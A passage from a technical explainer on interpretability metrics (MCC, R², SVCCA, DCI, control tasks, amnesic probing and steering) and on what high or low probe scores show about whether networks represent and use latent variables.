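(1 + ερ)/√(1 + ε² + 2ερ).

With the same mixing (ε = 0.5), MCC is 0.89 when the latents are uncorrelated and 0.99 when their correlation ρ is 0.9. It approaches 1 as ρ approaches 1 or −1. In the experiments by Joshi and colleagues, MCC reached 0.97 for a mixed representation. DCI's disentanglement score, by contrast, fell close to zero for even moderate mixing, so it barely distinguished a mixed representation from a useless one.

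R² has been recommended for correlated latents because it stayed at 1 for both the mixed and unmixed representations in an experiment. SVCCA would also stay at 1, since both representations are invertible linear functions of the latents. But the experiment included only representations that preserve all the information. If a layer contains just z₁ + z₂, the R² for each latent is (1 + ρ)/2, which rises with the correlation ρ between the latents, while the canonical correlations remain 1 and 0.

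#### Missing latents and the resistor circuit

MCC scores only the matched pairs, so it can be 1 even when latents are missing. With ten independent latents, MCC was 1 even when the representation kept only one of them, while R² fell in proportion to the number kept. The SVCCA score depends on how the canonical correlations are averaged. Averaging over the retained pairs gives 1, while dividing their sum by the total number of latents gives the proportion kept.

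The results for DCI are less clear. Joshi and colleagues prove that, with enough data, its disentanglement score stays at 1 as latents are removed, because latents that no coordinate predicts get no weight in the average. In their experiment, however, the score declined steadily.

A representation can omit a latent without losing information if the other latents determine it. In one version of the experiment, the omitted latent was the cube of another, and R² stayed close to 1. Even a linear probe would average 0.96 over ten latents, because a normally distributed latent explains 60% of the variance of its cube. In another version, the redundant latent depended jointly on two others. Every measure then scored the representation as if it lacked an independent latent. Joshi and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation, but a nonlinear probe with enough data should be able to learn such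 a function, so the result may partly reflect the probes and sample sizes they used.

The circuit from the first section contains both kinds of redundancy. Resistance R is a linear function of temperature T, R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)), and voltage V is the product of R and the current I. A layer that contains only T and I therefore has enough information to calculate all four variables.

Suppose I and R are independent and each has a standard deviation of 10% of its mean. A linear probe on T and I predicts T, R and I perfectly and V with an R² of 0.995, because a product is nearly linear when its factors vary little. The average R² is 0.999. SVCCA counts T and R as one dimension because each is a linear function of the other, which leaves three latent dimensions. The layer has a canonical correlation of 1 with two of them and 0 with the third, which is the small part of V that is not linear in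 T and I. Whitening gives this part the same weight as the others, so the SVCCA score is 0.67.

Applying PCA to the standardised latents with a 99% variance threshold would remove the third dimension, which has less than 0.1% of their variance, and the score would be 1. Keeping every latent dimension is normally safer, but here it makes a tiny curvature look like the loss of a third of the information. Listing the canonical correlations next to the R² for each latent would make the reason clear.

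#### Surplus dimensions

Real layers usually have far more dimensions than there are latents. Joshi and colleagues simulated this in several ways. When the extra coordinates were rescaled copies of single latents, every measure remained stable. When each coordinate was a linear mix of all the latents, DCI's disentanglement score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 coordinates per latent to about 0.80 with ten, although the latents were still thoroughly mixed. A researcher comparing a narrow layer with a wide one could easily mistake the higher score for better separation.

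R² collapsed when the representation combined nonlinear functions of single latents with extra coordinates that depended on several latents. Adding coordinates cannot make the best possible linear prediction worse, so the collapse probably came from fitting the probe to limited data. Extra coordinates also cannot lower the best possible correlation in SVCCA's correlation step, but that step is just as vulnerable to limited data. If the extra coordinates have high variance, SVCCA's PCA step can also drop a latent's direction for falling below the variance threshold, which lowers the score even with unlimited data.

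#### Random representations

Pure noise reached an MCC of 0.83 when the representation had as many dimensions as there were latents and half as many as there were examples. Held-out R² stayed near zero. Joshi and colleagues conclude that MCC is unreliable when the number of dimensions exceeds about a tenth of the number of examples.

That rule is too simple, because the chance level in their own analysis is roughly √(2 log m / n), which depends on more than the ratio m/n. The values they calculate correspond to ten dimensions, so a ratio of 0.5 means only 20 examples. With 500 dimensions and 1,000 examples, the ratio is the same, but a chance correlation has a standard deviation of only about 0.03. The largest of 500 such correlations would average about 0.1, so MCC could not be much higher than that by chance.

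For SVCCA, the in-sample correlation expected by chance depends on the ratio of retained components to examples. By the formula given earlier, 500 retained components and 1,000 examples produce a correlation of about 0.71 with any unrelated latent. In-sample SVCCA is therefore much more vulnerable to noise than MCC in large datasets, because it can combine all 500 components to match a latent, while MCC uses only one. On held-out examples, fitting no longer inflates the SVCCA correlations or R².

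### Choosing a measure

| Question | Suitable measure | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Can a linear map recover each latent from the layer? | Held-out R² for each latent | Correlated latents can hide a missing direction |
| How much of the space spanned by the latents is linearly recoverable? | Held-out SVCCA, divided by the number of latent dimensions | PCA may discard a low-variance latent, and the score doesn't identify which latent is missing |
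| Does each latent have its own coordinate? | MCC | Correlated latents raise it, and it can overlook missing ones |
| Does each coordinate help to predict only one latent? | DCI disentanglement | Surplus dimensions can raise it without any better separation |
| Do the layer and the latents arrange examples alike, up to rotation and scale? | CKA or orthogonal Procrustes | High-variance directions dominate, and unrelated neurons lower the score |
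| Which layers of two networks correspond? | CKA, checked against other measures | Losing many small components barely changes it |

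## What does a high or low score show about interpretability?

Researchers usually run a test like this to understand the network, for example to learn whether it tracks a ball's position and relies on it. A high held-out score supports some of the claims they might make but not others:

| Claim | Does a high held-out score support it? | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The layer contains information about the latents | Yes, on the sampled distribution | The held-out score itself |
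| A linear map can read the latents from the layer | Yes, on the sampled distribution | The held-out score itself |
| Single neurons or directions stand for single latents | No | MCC, DCI, or probes limited to a few neurons |
| The network uses the information | No | Interventions on the layer |
| The relation holds on new kinds of input | No | Combinations or ranges of latents missing from the fit |

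### How much of the work does the probe do?

A powerful probe can predict a variable by learning the task itself instead of using information already in the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 tags, from the word representations of the language model ELMo. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one random tag for all its occurrences. A probe can succeed at this only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus accuracy on the control task.

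| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe learned random tags almost as well as real ones, so its accuracy on real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The linear probe was far more selective. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word.

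Control tasks remain a common check, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as the baseline for probe accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they don't resemble real language. The word "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so pure memorisation is the best strategy.

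The same problem can arise with simulated data if a latent has a fixed value for each object. Suppose a dataset shows 20 objects of different weights, and a layer has a separate direction for each object. A linear regression then predicts weight perfectly on new images of these objects. It would predict 20 random numbers just as well, because any assignment of numbers to the objects is a linear combination of the 20 directions. Giving each object a random weight would expose this, as would testing on new objects. Shuffling the latents between images wouldn't, because it also breaks the link between each object and its number. If the simulator draws a new value of the latent for every image, as with the ball's position, there is no fixed value per object to memorise.

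### Do single neurons or directions stand for single latents?

SVCCA gives the same score for any invertible linear mix of the latents, so it can't show that a neuron stands for a latent. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, represent four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They generated about 380,000 training sentences from a grammar and labelled each one for all four concepts. Linear probes recognised the concepts they were trained on and performed at chance on the others, so the concepts were linearly readable. However, the models' own neurons did not score high on DCI disentanglement.

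The researchers also used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which represent a layer's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any input. Most SAE features were sensitive to a single concept, but each concept was spread over many features. A probe's accuracy generally kept improving until it used about ten features. One can run the same check on an ordinary layer by limiting the probe to the best one, two or ten neurons and seeing how quickly R² approaches the value for the whole layer.

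A linear map does give each latent a direction for reading it, but moving the layer along that direction may change other latents too. Suppose a layer has two neurons:

h₁ = z₁ + z₂
h₂ = z₂

The reading direction for z₁ is (1, −1), because h₁ − h₂ = z₁. But when z₁ increases by 1, the layer moves by (1, 0). If we add (1, −1) to the layer instead, the value we read for z₁ changes by 2 and the value for z₂ changes by −1. To change only z₁, we have to move the layer along z₁'s column of A in h = Az + b, not along its row of B in z = Bh + c. When the latents are known, we can estimate the columns of A by regressing the layer on the latents.

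Mueller and colleagues found that steering (changing activations to alter a model's behaviour) also had side effects. For each concept value, they took the SAE feature most correlated with it, set it to five times its maximum activation, and used probes on the final layer to measure the effect on every concept. Their selectivity score, which differs from Hewitt and Liang's, divides the intended effect by the sum of the effects on the other concepts. The mean score ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across the SAEs and models, so the side effects together usually exceeded the intended effect. Each side effect could still be small, because the sum covers every value of the three other concepts.

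Steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98, so interactions between features did not explain these side effects. A feature can therefore respond to one concept, act independently of other features and still change several concepts in the output. The experiment covered only four categorical concepts in artificial sentences, so it does not show how often this happens.

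### Does the network use the information?

The later layers of a network may not use information that a probe can extract. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for this by removing the information. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from the last layer of BERT, projected out the directions the classifier used, and repeated this until no linear classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, compared with about 94% of the time before any removal.

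| Property | Linear probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

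The probe could detect whether a word began a phrase, but removing that information did not make BERT's predictions worse. In a second experiment, which masked the words BERT had to predict, as in its training, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. BERT may use phrase boundaries only in earlier layers. Coarse part of speech is the clearest case of information that BERT uses, because removing it did much more damage than removing random directions. The result for grammatical dependency is harder to interpret, because removing it meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many random ones did almost as much damage.

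Across the six properties tested, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction was only about 0.09. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relation, but the phrase result alone shows that high probe accuracy doesn't imply that the model uses the property.

Many studies remove only the direction that a probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this is unreliable. If a layer stores a value y twice, as h = (y, y), a probe may read only the first neuron. Removing that neuron leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. Jiang trained small networks to track a running state, such as whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. In 58 of 60 cases, a new probe fitted after removing one direction came within 0.02 of the original accuracy.

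The shortcut was also misleading about whether the networks used the information. On two of the three tasks, removing one direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%, which suggested that the networks did not need the information. Jiang then removed one direction after another, as Elazar and colleagues had done. In nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, this eliminated between 78% and 98% of the networks' above-chance accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions eliminated at most 4%. Two larger pretrained models lost 71% and 89% on the odd-or-even task.

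For numerical latents, a projection removes all the linear information more quickly. Let c be the vector of covariances between each neuron and the latent. Projecting the activations onto the space perpendicular to c makes every neuron's covariance with the latent zero, so no weighted sum of neurons can predict the latent. In Jiang's example, c points along (1, 1), and removing that direction leaves no linear information about the latent. With d latents, removing at most d directions makes every canonical correlation on the same data zero.

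Nonlinear traces of the latent can remain after either kind of removal, so the network may still use the latent even if its output doesn't change. In one of Jiang's networks, removing 23 directions reduced a linear probe's performance to chance, but the network still solved the task.

The layer with the highest score may not be the one where intervening has the largest effect. In a Pythia-160M model fine-tuned to report how deeply brackets were nested, the probe was most accurate on the last layer. But removing the probe's direction had the largest effect four layers earlier, where it reduced the model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points.

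### Counting in vision-language models

El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, studied models that often gave the wrong answer even though a probe could predict the right one. They showed four vision-language models images of one to nine objects and asked how many there were. At each layer, they trained one set of probes to predict the true count and another to predict the model's answer. On the synthetic images, three of the four kinds of probe predicted the true count with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) above 80%. Two InternVL2 models answered only 24% to 43% of these questions correctly.

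The researchers tested whether the true count and the answer used the same directions by applying a measure based on SVCCA to the weights of the two probes. The score is the mean of the singular values of U_trueᵀU_answer, where the columns of U_true and U_answer are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the main directions in each probe's weights. They compared weights because both probes read the same activations, so comparing activations would give a trivially high score. The score was close to zero for the nonlinear probes and higher but still limited for the linear ones. They concluded that the models encode the true count but connect it only weakly to their answers.

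A low score on this measure is weaker evidence than a low score from ordinary SVCCA, because the measure compares directions in the space of neurons without accounting for how the neurons vary together. For example, in the layer h = (y, y), both neurons always have the same value. A probe that reads only the first neuron and a probe that reads only the second therefore have identical outputs, but their weights are perpendicular, so their score is 0. Correlating the two probes' outputs over the same images would avoid this problem.

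The steering experiment is more direct evidence. In the smallest model, El-Shangiti and colleagues added a vector that pointed from the probe's weights for the model's wrong answer towards its weights for the true count. Accuracy rose from about 27% to 46% on one dataset and by 6 to 8 percentage points on two others. Random directions made no difference or reduced accuracy. So the probe's directions can influence the answer. But choosing the vector requires knowing the true count, and the experiment doesn't show how much the model relies on these directions when nobody intervenes.

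### The case for linear tests

Linear readability is still useful because it lets a monitor estimate a latent with a single weighted sum, which takes little compute and is easy to inspect. El-Shangiti and colleagues built error detectors from their probes, some of which just checked whether the predicted true count and the predicted answer disagreed. Asking a model to reconsider only when a detector flagged an error raised accuracy by an average of 5.3 percentage points. On one dataset, accuracy rose from 34.6% to 50.2%, about as much as when the model reconsidered every answer.

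The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent high-level concepts as directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show when a direction for reading a concept also has a causal meaning. They consider a language model that chooses its next word from the inner products h · w_y, as in Roeder's theorem. The log odds of "queen" against "king" are then

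h · (w_queen − w_king).

If the difference vectors for all pairs of words that differ only in gender point in the same direction u, then h · u is a linear probe for gender in the output, up to a positive factor that depends on the pair.

Steering requires a second vector v, with v · u > 0 and v · u′ = 0 for the reading direction u′ of every concept that can vary independently of gender. Adding v to h raises the odds of "queen" against "king" without changing, for example, the odds of "King" against "king". In the two-neuron layer above, z₁ likewise has reading direction u = (1, −1) and steering direction v = (1, 0), and z₂ has reading direction u′ = (0, 1).

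Park and colleagues tested these ideas on LLaMA-2, with 27 concepts including gender, capitalisation and language. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words aligned with a common direction much better than the differences between randomly paired words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. After "Long live the", adding the gender vector made "queen" rather than "king" the most likely next word. Most interventions on other concepts also had the predicted effects.

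To calculate v from u, they assumed that independent concepts should be perpendicular under a suitable inner product, which they estimated from the covariance of the word vectors. Most independent concepts were nearly perpendicular under it. The forum post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this is weak evidence because such perpendicularity appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. In a space with thousands of dimensions, even random directions are nearly perpendicular. This objection doesn't affect the steering results.

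The theorem covers concepts expressed in the words the model outputs, and only the representation from which the model directly computes word probabilities, not intermediate layers. A layer can be linear in a simulator's latent even if the output doesn't depend on that latent, so the theorem doesn't imply that the latent has a causal role.

Klindt and colleagues prove that if the representation is a rotation or reflection of the true latents, and the costs of states and actions don't change under rotation, the best plan in the learned space is also the best plan in the true one. A perfect SVCCA score doesn't guarantee this stricter relation. A layer containing 5z₁ and z₂ can also get a perfect score, but a planner minimising squared distance to a goal in that layer would give errors in z₁ 25 times as much weight as errors in z₂.

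*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. SVCCA's correlation step tests the version that treats representations as the same if an invertible linear transformation maps one to the other. That version is too permissive for a method that relies on distances or angles, which can change under such a transformation.

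### New combinations of latents

A linear probe can be perfect on the combinations of latents used to fit it and fail on others. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, study this problem in layers that represent more latents than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. This can work if only a few latents are active at a time. Suppose three latents take values between 0 and 1, exactly two are active on any input, and a layer has two neurons:

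h₁ = z₁ − z₃
h₂ = z₂ − z₃

We want to know whether z₁ is above 0.5. If the fitting set contains only the pairs (z₁, z₂) and (z₂, z₃), the rule "h₁ is above 0.5" is always right, because h₁ equals z₁ in the first pair, while in the second z₁ is 0 and h₁ is never positive. But when z₁ and z₃ are active together, z₃ cancels part of z₁. If both are uniformly distributed, the rule finds only a quarter of the cases where z₁ is above 0.5, and its accuracy for this pair is 62.5%. We can still recover z₁ from the layer using z₁ = h₁ + max(0, −h₁, −h₂), which holds for all three pairs but is nonlinear.

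Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested larger versions of this problem, with up to 10,000 latents mixed by a random matrix. The first latent appeared only with latents from one half of the list during fitting, and only with latents from the other half during the test. With up to 500 latents, a linear probe was 83% accurate on the new combinations, while a sparse coding method, which searches for a small set of active latents that explains each activation vector, was 92% accurate. With the true mixing matrix, the same kind of search was about 97% accurate at every size. When sparse coding had to learn the matrix for larger numbers of latents, it did worse than the linear probe.

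The evidence from real language models is weaker. On eight text classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8% and the linear probe 95.6%, but the test texts did not contain deliberately withheld combinations of concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public natural-language benchmark that withholds known combinations.

A linear relation can also fail on new inputs without superposition. In the ball images, for example, a regression from pixels to position that was fitted to balls at full brightness would predict only half the true displacement for balls at half brightness.

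A simulator makes such tests easy. For example, a researcher can leave all images with a dim ball on the left out of the fitting set, then test only on those images. If the network saw such images in training, this tests whether the linear map fitted on the other images also works for these. To test whether the network itself generalises, the researcher must also leave them out of its training data.

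### What a low score leaves open

A low held-out score with plenty of data means that no linear map from the retained components recovers the listed latents well. The layer may still contain them in another form.

In the counting study, for example, a probe that predicted the count as a single weighted sum did poorly, especially in later layers. A circular probe, which read the count from an angle in a plane, did much better, and so did a linear classifier with separate weights for each count.

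Suppose two neurons contain the cosine and sine of 36° times the count. The result of SVCCA then depends on how we encode the counts from one to nine:

| Encoding of the count | Latent dimensions | SVCCA score |
|---|---|---|
| One number | 1 | 0.89 |
| One-hot columns | 8 | 0.25 |
| Cosine and sine of the angle | 2 | 1 |

When counts are encoded as one-hot vectors, the score is low because two neurons can match at most two of the eight dimensions. A linear classifier that chooses the nearest of nine directions would still identify every count. When the count is encoded as a single number, the score looks high, but rounding the linear prediction gives the right count only for two, five and eight. The circular probe performed better, but this does not prove that the models arrange counts in a circle, since the linear classifier also did well.

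Superposition can produce a low score even when the layer is an exact linear function of the latents. The squared canonical correlations cannot add up to more than the number of neurons, so with 10,000 uncorrelated latents in 512 neurons, the average R² is at most about 5%. If only a few latents are active at once, a method that exploits this sparsity may still recover them. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that with a million latents, 100 of them active at once, linear recovery requires about 20,000 dimensions, compared with about 920 for nonlinear recovery.

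PCA may also have removed a low-variance latent, which a higher threshold would reveal. Or the list of latents may be wrong. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a representation that stores a voltage V as two numbers a₁ and a₂, with V = √(a₁² + a₂²). If a₁ and a₂ vary independently and symmetrically around zero, no weighted sum of them correlates with V. The score would then be 0 against V but 1 against a₁ and a₂. A nonlinear probe would find V in this layer, but it wouldn't show which variables belong on the list.

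### Variables that nobody listed

SVCCA can only find variables that the researcher has already named. Even when the simulator's list of latents is complete, the layer may also encode functions of those latents that nobody thought to test, such as whether the ball touches the edge of the image.

The counting study found that the smallest model's activations contained information about whether its answer was wrong, a variable that a list of the objects, colours and positions in the image would not have included. Probes for the answer itself had F1 scores of only 60% to 65%, but probes on the same activations for whether the answer was wrong scored above 90%.

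SAEs search for features without a list of concepts to look for, but someone then has to work out what each feature means. Mueller and colleagues also found that supervised probes matched concepts known in advance much better than SAE features did, except when the concepts were very strongly correlated in the training data. In simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, the directions that SAEs learned were often far from the true ones, and a better method of inferring which features were active did not fix this.
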